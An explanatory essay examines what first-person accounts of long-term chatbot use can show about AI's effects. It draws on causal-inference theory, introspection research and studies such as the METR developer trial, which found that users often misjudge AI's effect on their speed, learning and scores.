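# What first-person reports of long-term AI use can and cannot establish about AI's effects

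## What is a first-person report of AI's effects, and what can it claim?

A first-person report of AI's effects is a person's own account of what using AI has done to them. The AI is usually a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini, which the person has often used daily for months or years. Some people say it has made them sharper, faster or more confident. Others say they think less, remember less or cannot do without it, and a few describe falling into delusion. Researchers collect these accounts, newspapers print them, and courts and legislatures have begun to hear them, partly because so little other evidence covers years of ordinary use. How much an account proves depends on what the person is claiming and on what else could have led an honest person to claim it.

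### The forms of evidence

In an autoethnography, researchers analyse their own experience in writing. Ellis, Adams and Bochner (2011), in *Autoethnography*, describe the method as a cross between autobiography and ethnography, the study of a culture from close up. The writer has to use the story to explain something about the culture, not just tell it well. One recent example, *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), draws on two months of living alongside a personalised AI agent and on twelve interviews with people who met the agent in a shared social group.

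A diary study has participants record their experiences repeatedly, close to when they happen. For *Generative Confidants* (2026), people who sought emotional support from chatbots spent two weeks answering 12 questions within a few hours of each conversation, and could attach the transcript. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), 25 patients wrote 587 entries in four weeks about using chatbots for their health. Recording experiences soon after they happen leaves less time to forget them, but the entries don't show what the same weeks would have been like without the chatbot.

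In retrospective interviews and surveys, people describe their past experiences. Some surveys question the same people more than once. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and 439 of them responded again about a year later. A testimonial is a public account of benefit or harm given outside any study, such as a newspaper column or a forum post.

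Researchers compare all of these with two other kinds of evidence, logged usage and controlled experiments. Logged usage is a machine record of a person's activity with an AI system, such as timestamps and chat transcripts. Companies hold these records, and users can also export their own chat history and give it to researchers, which is called data donation. A controlled experiment assigns people or tasks, usually at random, to AI use or to a comparison condition. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) used both kinds of evidence. It was a randomised study of 981 people that also measured their daily time with the chatbot, and individual averages ranged from about one minute to about 28 minutes.

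Studies can combine these forms. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) placed a diary study inside an experiment in which participants spent eight days learning about nutrition through either ChatGPT or Google Search. In *The interpreter as developer* (2026), a conference interpreter wrote an autoethnography of building a work tool with a chatbot's help. The interpreter checked this account against timestamped logs because one person had been developer, user and researcher at once.

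### What the reports look like

*Feeling Guilty Being a c(ai)borg* (Aal, Aal and colleagues, 2025) uses "c(ai)borg" for a human augmented by AI, and three of its seven authors describe becoming one. The first, an enthusiast since 2023, writes that talking ideas through with AI sharpens his thinking. The second had to give a formal response to three conference talks from brief summaries alone. ChatGPT produced a draft that needed only minor edits, and the audience loved her response, but she felt guilty rather than proud. The third, a Belarusian speaker who publishes in English, says that AI has cut hours of transcribing and translating interviews to one. He also finds that the polished English loses nuances of the place he writes about.

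Aal and colleagues read these statements as a passage from guilt to empowerment. The statements only partly support that reading, since all three writers still report guilt and one still asks whether he is compromising his skills. The wording is also not entirely their own. Aal and colleagues disclose at the end of the paper that they used ChatGPT to rephrase and organise drafts of the first-person passages, and DeepL, a translation program, to put the German transcripts into English. A reader judging how strongly somebody felt is therefore relying partly on a chatbot's choice of words. Aal and colleagues want to see whether a wider and more varied population shares their feelings.

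A journalist's testimonial suggests the opposite. Harder (2026), in *Finish Line*, a newsletter from the news outlet Axios, describes her first months covering AI and energy there. She noticed a difference in her mind early on and began taking notes. In the web version, Axios' *How AI is affecting me as a human (and journalist)*, she writes that she retains less of what she reads and hears, that learning a new subject feels heavier, and that AI tempts her to be lazy. But she had just started a new job on a new beat, which could also have strained her memory, and she cites a study that found lower mental engagement among students who wrote essays with ChatGPT before describing her own symptoms. Her use peaked in late October and she then cut back, but she doesn't say whether her memory recovered, which would have been the most useful detail in the piece. She does call her account one person's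 snapshot.

Her chief executive, Jim VandeHei, describes a different year in Axios' *Confessions of an AI lab rat* (2026). He reports using AI for one to two hours a day and writing and accomplishing more than at any other time in his life, but also sleeping less and feeling more anxious. He doubts that the bad nights are a coincidence, but doesn't consider whether the accomplishments might be. Nine days later, in *Jim VandeHei* (2026), a column on writing with AI, he again says that he is thinking and writing better than ever.

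The most thorough of these works, *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), is an ethnography of 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, all but a few of them recruited as daily chatbot users. The main participants submitted short videos of three notable experiences with AI, then gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work. Twelve gave a further interview. In each country, the team also brought in a friend or relative of each of four participants to find differences between how people described themselves and what others saw. Google paid for the research and employed several of the authors, a possible source of bias in the finding that users feel better off.

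Participants most often reported a gain in agency, the ability to act on the world according to one's own goals. The gains ranged from finishing small tasks to thinking clearly, handling emotions, dealing with other people and, less often, dealing with institutions. In Singapore, Charmaine (the names are pseudonyms) credited AI with her higher pay. Rhonda, an American business owner, felt that it had taken her from 60 per cent of her potential to over 80, even though a chatbot had promised her an investor presentation and then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to deliver it. Travis enjoyed the help with data analysis but feared he was "getting dumb". Isaac used AI often and noticed no change in himself.

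Beacock and colleagues caution that some of the gains may be illusory or may consist of confidence without new skills or material benefits, and that a boost today may reduce ability later. They add that ethnographic data cannot establish causes with certainty, though it does show how people explain their own lives.

### Six claims in one account

A first-person report can contain six different claims: that using AI felt a certain way, that some event happened, that the person changed, that AI caused the change, that AI has an average effect of a certain size on people, and that the experience is common. These claims need different evidence, and a person can be right about one and wrong about another.

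Harder reports that learning feels heavier, and she is the best and perhaps the only witness to that feeling, though how well people know their own minds is a separate question. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competence with AI, accepts self-report for subjective things such as confidence but is cautious about using self-ratings to measure proficiency. Autoethnographers also mostly aim to convey experience. For Ellis and colleagues, a valid autoethnography strikes readers as lifelike and possible, and readers test how far it generalises by comparing it with their own lives. That is a sensible standard for conveying what something was like, but an account could meet it and still be wrong about whether the writer's memory had declined.

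Events are easier to check. A transcript would show whether the chatbot promised Rhonda her presentation, and payslips would show whether Charmaine's pay went up.

Showing that a person has changed requires two measurements on the same scale, one of them from before the suspected change. For Harder, that might be a recall test from her last job and another from her new one. Almost nobody has the earlier result, because people rarely test themselves before they have a reason to worry. *PAUSE* (2026), a self-check for people who hand mental work to AI, carries its developer's warning that someone whose critical thinking has decayed may also have lost the ability to notice. Even two good tests would not show why the score changed. That requires an estimate of how the person would have done without AI.

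To estimate an average effect, researchers must compare many people who use AI with many similar people who don't, ideally by assigning them at random. The average may still be a poor guide to how AI affected any one of them. If half of all users gained ten points on a measure of concentration and half lost ten, the average effect would be zero, yet every user who reported a large change would be correct. Estimates of how common an experience is also depend on who is asked. Two weeks after Harder's column, Axios' *Finish Line* (2026) printed replies from readers it had asked how they found AI most useful. The replies show some uses that people value, but counting them could not show how many readers AI had helped, still less how many it had harmed.

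### What "effect" means

The usual definition comes from statistics. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the effect of a cause on a single unit, here a person, as a difference between two outcomes:

effect on person *u* = *Y*ₜ(*u*) − *Y*ᶜ(*u*)

*Y* is the outcome being measured, such as a score on a memory test. *Y*ₜ(*u*) is person *u*'s score with AI (the treatment), and *Y*ᶜ(*u*) is the score the same person would have got over the same period without it (the comparison condition). For someone who used AI, *Y*ᶜ(*u*) is the counterfactual. Nobody can observe both scores, because the person either used AI during that period or did not. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

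In Holland's model, a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative, so a claim about AI's effect needs to specify what AI use is being compared with. "Without AI" could mean with a search engine, with a patient colleague or with no help. A chatbot might improve someone's work compared with no help but make no difference compared with the colleague. *Learning by Chatting?* used Google Search without its AI overviews as the alternative. People who report on their own lives seldom say which alternative they have in mind.

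People who report on their own AI use usually take their earlier self as the counterfactual, as in "I could read for two hours before, and now I can't." Holland shows that such a comparison makes two assumptions. Temporal stability means that the outcome without AI would be the same this year as it was last year. Causal transience means that going through the first condition, and being measured in it, doesn't affect the later result. Both are reasonable for a light switch, Holland's own example, but much less so for a person, who over a year gets older and may change jobs, sleep badly or have children. Giving up AI for a month and comparing again doesn't solve the problem, because if long use has worn down a skill, a month without AI won't return the person to where they would be if they had never used it.

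### A reported change as a sum

The change that a person actually went through has two parts: the effect of AI, and whatever would have changed anyway. What the person reports has further parts, since the report passes through a judgement of the present, a memory of the past and a choice of words. So one can write:

reported change = AI's effect + other causes in the same period + response shift + memory error + pressure on what the person says

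*Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* (Hartman, 2009) explains why patients sincerely report improvement after treatments that do nothing. Many illnesses go away on their own. People also tend to seek help when they feel worst, so they will probably measure better next time whatever the doctor does. This may matter for the Beacock interviews, in which people with unstable lives reported the largest gains. Angela, who credited AI with reversing her prediabetes and getting an abusive manager fired, had recently lost a parent and was working several jobs. AI may well have helped her, but some people in that position recover considerably without it.

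Response shift is a change in the standard by which people rate themselves, so they may rate the same level of concentration seven one year and five the next. Memory error is a mistake about what one was like before. Pressure can also affect what people say, even when they aren't lying. They may lean towards the answer they think the researcher wants, which is called the demand effect, or be influenced by politeness, professional reputation or the wish to tell a good story. For example, in one university course, Writing Commons' *Autoethnographic Study*, students must summarise research on whether AI weakens thinking and then write, for a grade, about whether it has weakened their own.

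An invented case shows how the terms add up. Marta, an analyst, has used a chatbot daily for a year, and an interviewer asks how AI has affected her concentration, rated from 0 to 100. Suppose a perfect test would have given her 70 a year ago and would give her 64 today, but a new baby and broken sleep caused the whole drop, so she would be at 64 even without the chatbot. Her new team is full of fast readers, so she judges herself more strictly and rates her 64 as a 59. She also remembers last year's 70 as a 74. She therefore feels a decline of 15 points, and because the interviewer seems to expect bad news, she reports 18.

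| Part of the reported change | Points |
|---|---|
| AI's effect (64 with AI, 64 without) | 0 |
| Other causes: the baby, the lost sleep | −6 |
| Response shift: a stricter standard | −5 |
| Memory error: 70 remembered as 74 | −4 |
| Pressure from the question | −3 |
| Reported change | −18 |

Marta sincerely reports that her concentration has fallen by 18 points. It has fallen, but by only a third of that, and AI caused none of the decline. She would have given the same answer if the lost sleep had lowered her concentration by 11 points and the chatbot had raised it by five, even though AI would then have helped her.

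## How well do people know what goes on in their own minds?

Marta misjudged her own concentration, although nobody was better placed to observe it. Introspection means forming judgements about one's own mental states and processes by attending to them. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists distrusted it as evidence. The more recent dispute is about which questions people can answer by introspection and which they answer by guessing, often without noticing that they are guessing.

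### Explaining one's own behaviour

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

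In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising this pair made them more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, memorising the words raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

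People also report being influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, and leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had added to the emotional impact.

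Nisbett and Wilson propose that when people are asked why they did or felt something, they judge what would plausibly cause it instead of remembering what did. They base this judgement on theories they share with the people around them, and it feels like introspection. A woman who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the guests may only have worked out why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that no one she strongly disliked was there.

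If that is right, an outsider with the same theories should do just as well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file and varying five details in it, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how each detail had influenced them. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed each detail's influence from short summaries. For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects (1 would be perfect agreement), but the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For ratings of how much they liked her, the readers' reports correlated −0.31 with the real effects and 0.89 with the outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a correct report is no evidence of self-awareness unless it is more accurate than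 an outsider's guess.

That is a useful test, but the evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Each correlation compares group averages across only five details, so individual readers may have known more than the correlations indicate. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also accept that people may often have been right that another cause mattered more. In the detergent experiment, about half of the students who gave the expected answers would presumably have given them without the cue, and for them "my mother uses Tide" may be a correct explanation. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a defence of introspection, argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment are wrong about what introspection is supposed to observe.

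Nisbett and Wilson grant that a person knows what she is attending to and what sensations she has, and knows her emotions and plans better than an observer does. But they doubt that she can observe the processes that produced them.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, call Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, and complain that no experimental programme followed it up. One difficulty was that the older experiments mostly compared groups, so they could rarely show that a particular person's explanation was false. The same team had already developed a method that avoided this problem.

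In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at once in 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 per cent. Including every later sign of suspicion, the figure was at most 26 per cent. People were no more likely to notice the switch when the two faces looked less alike.

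Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between people's explanations of their real choices and of the switched ones. Some people cited features that only the wrong face had. Others described the face they had picked, for instance praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so they still had some memory of their choice. Johansson said that interviews afterwards had ruled out embarrassment as an explanation, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. In a thesis at Lund University, Vogel found that people miss false feedback even when told to look for it.

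People can therefore explain a choice fluently and confidently without remembering how they made it. But these participants had chosen within seconds, had little reason to care about their choices, and were holding the wrong photograph when the experimenter asked for their reasons. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with 30 students to see whether better questions would help. After two of the three switches, they asked for reasons in the usual way. After the other, they left the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes before turning it over.

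The interviewer asked the student to return to the moment of choosing, picture the two faces again and describe step by step what had happened, including which face she looked at first, what she looked at next and how she knew that she had decided. The interviewer never asked "why", because that question invites justifications. Students detected 80 per cent of the switches after this interview and 33 per cent without it, even though the interviewed students had to remember the face for far longer.

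The gap is large, though the study is small and the interviewer knew which photographs were false. Petitmengin and colleagues checked that the interviewer gave no hints about what the chosen face looked like. They do not rule out that the interviewer's manner showed a wish for students to notice the switch, but reply that such a wish would only have made the interviewer apply the method more carefully. They also take the result as strong support for the students' descriptions of how they chose, which seems to go too far. Spotting the wrong face proves that a student remembered the right one, but not that she chose it for the smile she mentioned. A student who had chosen it for its position on the table could have passed the same test.

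### Mistakes about the present moment

The philosopher Schwitzgebel (2007) argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* that people can be wrong about what they are experiencing now, not only about its causes. In one of his examples, his wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely looks for anger and finds none, but by his own account he is usually wrong, because she reads his face better than he introspects.

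Schwitzgebel gives an example from vision that readers can check for themselves. Most people believe that they see a wide area of their desk sharply at any one moment. He borrows a test in which a person stares straight ahead, holds a playing card they haven't looked at out to one side at arm's length, and moves it slowly towards the centre. Most people can't name the card until it is surprisingly close to the centre. This shows a limit of eyesight rather than of experience, so he also asks people to attend to the edges of their vision while their eyes move normally. Most of those he has spoken to conclude that only a tiny area was ever clear, and that they had been wrong about an experience they had had all their lives.

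He also describes a seminar at which professional philosophers spent a week discussing whether thinking has an experience of its own, apart from inner speech, images and feelings. At the end, 17 said it did and 8 said it did not. Unless their minds differ enormously, some of them were wrong about their own experience.

Schwitzgebel accepts that people can hardly be far wrong about vivid pain or a bright colour in front of them. His hardest cases concern the structure of experience, such as whether joy is located in the head or whether thought has a feel, and most first-person reports about AI don't depend on such questions. His failure to notice his own anger about the dishes is more troubling, because anger is an ordinary state and he had an ordinary motive for missing it. He suspects that people are so confident about their inner lives because nobody can ever decisively prove them wrong.

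### When verbal reports are reliable

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argues that people can accurately report what they are attending to or have just attended to. In their model, this information passes through short-term memory, which holds only a few items and soon loses them. People asked later must retrieve what they can from long-term memory, and they may fill the gaps with inference. People can't report what they never attended to.

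People can report some of their mental steps accurately, but not all of them. When people say aloud what they are doing during a task, their words match their behaviour very closely. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people put the card where they had said they would in all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But practice makes steps automatic, and people can't report those. A beginner multiplying 17 by 45 can list the intermediate sums, but nobody can say how they retrieved the answer to three plus four.

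The way a question is asked also affects how far the answer can be trusted. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether someone solved a puzzle by aiming for an intermediate goal. Someone who answers "yes" to "Did you use this goal?" could be guessing, but someone who mentions the goal unprompted, at the right point in their account, probably remembers it. General questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" are even worse, because people may base their answers on how they think such tasks should be done.

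Ericsson and Simon think that Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked for information their subjects had never had. The detergent experiment, for example, compares students who had memorised the word pairs with students who had not. No student could remember what he would have answered without the pairs, because he never made that comparison. Nisbett and Wilson say they often asked their questions within seconds, while Ericsson and Simon think the delay was usually long enough for the relevant memories to fade. But the private facts that Nisbett and Wilson accept people can know, such as the focus of their attention, are the ones Ericsson and Simon expect people to report well.

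The psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed descriptive experience sampling, a method in which people report on brief, recent moments. A person carries a device that beeps at random during ordinary life, and at each beep she notes what she was experiencing. She collects about six moments in a day, and an investigator interviews her about each one within 24 hours. They repeat the procedure on further days (Heavey, Hurlburt and Lefforge, *Descriptive Experience Sampling*, 2010). The aim is to capture what Hurlburt and Heavey (2015) call pristine experience, meaning experience not shaped by the intention to observe it. According to *Pristine Inner Experience and Descriptive Experience Sampling*, most other methods produce an unknown mixture of experience, faulty recall and people's beliefs about themselves.

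Six moments are a small part of a day, and no outside record shows whether the interview has made a description more accurate or only more detailed. In *Comparing Two Methods for Exploring Consciousness* (2024), four people did a mental imagery task and went through both Hurlburt's interview and one of the kind Petitmengin uses. Hurlburt's method brought out fine visual detail, and the other brought out how the experience unfolded over time. Both sets of descriptions could be true, but the method clearly affects which parts of an experience are reported.

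### Four things a long-term user might say

A report deserves more trust if it describes a state rather than its cause, covers a single episode rather than a general trait, and is made soon after the experience. A trained interviewer who keeps bringing the speaker back to the episode will probably get a more accurate account than the speaker would give unprompted, provided the interviewer doesn't suggest the answers. Most first-person reports of long-term AI use are made long after the experience and make general claims about causes, but they also contain more trustworthy evidence.

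If a user says "I felt relief when it answered" minutes after the exchange, there is little reason to doubt that she felt it. Relief is a state, she was probably attending to it, and she is describing one occasion. Schwitzgebel's dishes example suggests some caution about mild or embarrassing feelings, so a user who insists that she was *not* upset when the chatbot went offline deserves slightly less trust. The diary keepers in *Generative Confidants* reported promptly by the standards of most research on AI use, but Ericsson and Simon would already expect gaps after a few hours. The first user's report is also better evidence of when she felt relief than of why. She may have felt relieved because she had finally put the problem into words, which she could also have done in a letter.

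A user who says of a chatbot "I now reach for it first" is mainly making a claim about her behaviour. She knows this from seeing herself do it, much as a colleague at the next desk would, and a record of her computer use could confirm it. She is probably right about what she did this morning. But "now" and "first" are claims about change and frequency, so she has to rely on the occasions that come to mind and her memory of earlier habits. She may also understate the habit if practice has made opening the chatbot automatic, because she may do it many times a day without noticing.

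Someone who says "I think less deeply" is drawing an inference, because she can't observe depth the way she observes relief. She may notice that work takes less effort, that she stops sooner or that she has fewer ideas of her own, and she then has to judge what those signs mean. Less effort is ambiguous, because thinking also feels easier when someone gets better at it and the intermediate steps become automatic. Travis, in the Beacock interviews, may have been right to fear that he was "getting dumb", but a test of his reasoning would be much better evidence than his impression of it. A researcher can still learn from such a report that something about the person's thinking has come to bother her, and perhaps what to test.

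"AI made me think less deeply" deserves the least trust, even from someone careful and honest, because it claims both that her thinking changed and that AI caused the change. To know the cause, she would need Holland's counterfactual, the same year without AI, which she never experienced. She has a theory instead. Chatbots are new and conspicuous, and she can read in newspapers that they weaken thinking. Nisbett and Wilson note that people look for causes as large as the effects they want to explain. Insomniacs in one study blamed stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked an overheated bedroom. A user who feels that her mind has changed may likewise blame AI before considering a smaller change, such as having started to answer email in bed.

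A woman who says that a year of daily chatbot use has made her feel duller may still be right. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to name a cause correctly when it is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible rivals, and heavy AI use could meet those conditions for some people. They also compare people's explanations with those an outsider would give. By that test, her explanation adds little, because a stranger who knew only that she had used a chatbot every day for a year and felt duller would probably blame the chatbot too. She would add more by reporting that on Tuesday she had begun listing objections to a proposal, and that she stopped at the second when the chatbot's list appeared. A stranger could not have guessed that. Her report would cover one recent episode and things she had attended to, and it would describe a way in which AI could reduce her thinking. Whether she thought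 less over the whole year would still depend on how often this happened and what she did with the time it saved.

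## Do users judge AI's effect on their performance correctly?

When a user says that AI makes her faster, or better at spotting fake news, other people can test her claim. Several research teams have asked people to judge their own performance with AI and also measured it. Many of the judgements were wrong, some by a wide margin, although people knew some things about their work quite well.

### Slower, but feeling faster

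The best-known comparison comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects, whose code is public. The programmers had an average of five years' experience with their own project. Each listed real tasks the project needed, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that task. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

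The trial measured the percentage change in time:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI not allowed) − 1

Before the study, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20 per cent, but tasks had taken 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate. A group of 34 economists predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38 per cent.

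The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from 2 to 39 per cent more time with AI, so the slowdown could have been trivial or severe. The 20 per cent saving the programmers estimated is far outside that range. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that they misjudged AI's effect than that AI slowed them down much.

The programmers reported their own working times, which weakens the study as a test of self-report. But they reported each task separately, and most recorded their screens, so the researchers could check reported times against the recordings. Programmers who expected AI to help would also be more likely to understate their times with AI than to overstate them, which would make the measured slowdown too small.

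The recordings show that when AI was allowed, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. One programmer reported wasting at least an hour on an AI solution before throwing it away.

These findings all come from the tools of early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so they are little evidence of how much today's far stronger tools speed programmers up. Becker and colleagues also warn that even the tools they tested might help more on new projects or unfamiliar code. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of programmers at Microsoft, cites research based on usage records in which programmers with AI completed more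 code changes, with increases ranging from a few per cent to over 60 per cent. METR had trouble recruiting participants for its own later trial.

The programmers' mistake is less likely to go out of date, because it doesn't seem to come from a poor sense of time. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, so they could tell a long task from a short one. But they misjudged the difference AI made. Each programmer did each task only once, so they never saw Holland's other outcome, the time the same task would have taken under the other condition.

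They may also have mistaken ease for speed. Some said working with AI took less effort, and an experiment on much smaller tasks gives some support to the idea that people confuse the two. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, asked one sample of Americans to predict how long they would need for jobs such as adding numbers or writing a thank-you note. A second sample, which partly overlapped with the first, did the jobs with or without a chatbot, assigned at random, while a hidden timer ran.

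| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds without AI | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| Seconds with AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Seconds saved by AI | 55.7 | 7.5 |

People predicted their times without AI well but badly underestimated their times with it. Prompting took an average of 49 seconds, longer than they had expected the whole job to take. Those who used the chatbot did find the jobs easier, rating their effort at 1.74 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 for those who worked without it. Someone who notices the lower effort could easily assume that the job also took less time.

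In a further experiment, a little practice with AI made the error worse. People who had just done two jobs with AI agreed less strongly with the true statement that easy jobs were quicker to do alone. Yu and colleagues tested this within a single session, so months of use might still correct the error. But the programmers in the METR trial had already used chatbots for tens to hundreds of hours, and that experience had not corrected their error.

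Over longer periods, it is harder to tell whether users misjudge AI's effect or the measurements miss it. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) covers two years of activity in 703 code repositories at NAV IT, a public-sector IT organisation in Norway. Programmers felt more productive after AI tools arrived, but their recorded activity did not rise significantly. The records counted things like lines of code and how often people saved changes, so a programmer who wrote better code in fewer lines would look less active. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants, likewise concludes that the reported effects are often positive but depend on how researchers measure them.

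### Three times faster, but worth how much?

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and managers. It asked how much AI increased their speed, measured by how much longer their tasks would have taken without it. It also asked, in three different ways, how much AI increased the value of their work to them, their team or their bosses. The median answer for speed was 3x, and the medians for value ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

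These answers are consistent because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and, without AI, would spend all of them on data analysis. With AI, she spends 36 hours on analysis, at her old speed, and four hours on a website to display her data. The website would have taken her 120 hours to build by hand, but it is worth only as much to her project as six hours of analysis.

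| | Hours with AI | Hours needed without AI | Value, in hours of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Website | 4 | 120 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 156 | 42 |

She did 156 hours' worth of work in 40 hours, so she can honestly say that AI made her 3.9 times as fast. But the value of her week rose by only 5 per cent, from 40 hours of analysis to 42. She would never have built the website by hand, so the time that would have taken is a poor measure of the website's value. The METR trial largely avoided this problem because the programmers listed their tasks before the coin flip. A person describing a year of AI use has no such list, so "I get three times as much done" may be true of tasks that hardly matter.

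METR also doubts that the value figures are accurate. Two differently worded value questions were meant to measure the same quantity, but people gave noticeably different answers to them. METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had published some of the work, and METR was confident that both had overstated its value. It was suspicious of two more because their accounts did not fit what it knew of AI agents. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought the gain was in quantity or speed. The last two had given too little detail to judge. These were the most extreme answers in the survey, and METR relied on its own impressions, so the check doesn't show that a typical answer of 2 times is too high.

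METR's staff gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the trial. But they might have lowered them too far, or AI might be less suited to their work, and nobody measured their output to find out.

The survey's median respondent put the value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. March 2025 falls within the period of the METR trial, in which programmers felt faster but were slower. The survey covered different people and many kinds of work, so 1.3 may be right for them. METR notes that this figure is close to what the programmers in the trial had believed. The same bias could have produced both answers, so their agreement is no evidence that either group was correct.

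### Feeling taught

Some long-term users say that AI has taught them something. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked people whether it had, and also tested the skill it was supposed to have taught. Sixty-seven people completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the same items again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

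Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points with the chatbot. It would probably have risen less in ordinary use, because the researchers had removed the six items that the chatbot got wrong. When people judged new items alone straight after the conversations, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, and almost all of the fall came from fake items. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points over the month. This fall could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7.

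Participants also wrote about whether they felt the AI had taught them to tell true from false, and Rani and colleagues grouped them by how their answers changed. Eighteen were sceptical at first but came to feel that they had learned, and another 12 were positive throughout. By this count, 30 of the 67 ended the month believing that the AI had helped them learn. One of them complained in the first session that the chatbot cited no sources, and wrote in the last that it had taught them to check a story against several credible sources. The grouping is rough, as two people appear as examples in more than one group.

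Rani and colleagues describe the 18 as feeling more skilled while their performance declined. But the accuracy figures cover all 67 people, so some of the 18 may have improved. The scores from the start of each session limit how large such gains could be. If all 30 who felt taught had gained ten points and the other 37 had stayed level, the average of these scores would have risen by about 4.5 points, more than the confidence interval allows. So large gains among the 30 are unlikely unless the others got much worse.

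The study had no group that did the sessions without AI, so it can't show that AI caused either fall. Participants may have been tired by the end of a session, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge, or bored by the third session. They might even have done worse without the chatbot, in which case some of them were right to credit it. The results are better evidence that people can feel that a chatbot has taught them something when their group has not measurably improved.

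Some participants described their own role quite well. One wrote in the last session that the chatbot had checked the stories while they themselves had been "fairly passive", which describes their behaviour rather than judging their skill.

### Guessing one's own score

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024, originally titled *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*) reports two experiments in which people estimated their own test scores. In the first, 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT available. On average, they got 13.0 right but guessed that they had got 16.5. In an earlier study, people without AI averaged 9.5 on the same questions.

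The second experiment, with 452 people, had its own group without AI and promised extra money for accurate guesses. People without AI overestimated their scores just as much as people with it. The earlier result therefore may not be evidence that AI makes people overconfident, although a statistical model of the data also suggested that it does.

| | Guessed score | Actual score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
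| With AI | 17.1 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 13.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Difference | 3.5 | 3.6 | |

*AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item about the work from the Finnish research institute HIIT, therefore has a misleading headline. People overestimated themselves both with and without AI. But the bottom row of the table shows that their guesses alone were enough to work out AI's average effect almost exactly. Both groups overestimated by about the same amount, so subtracting one group's average guess from the other's cancels the error.

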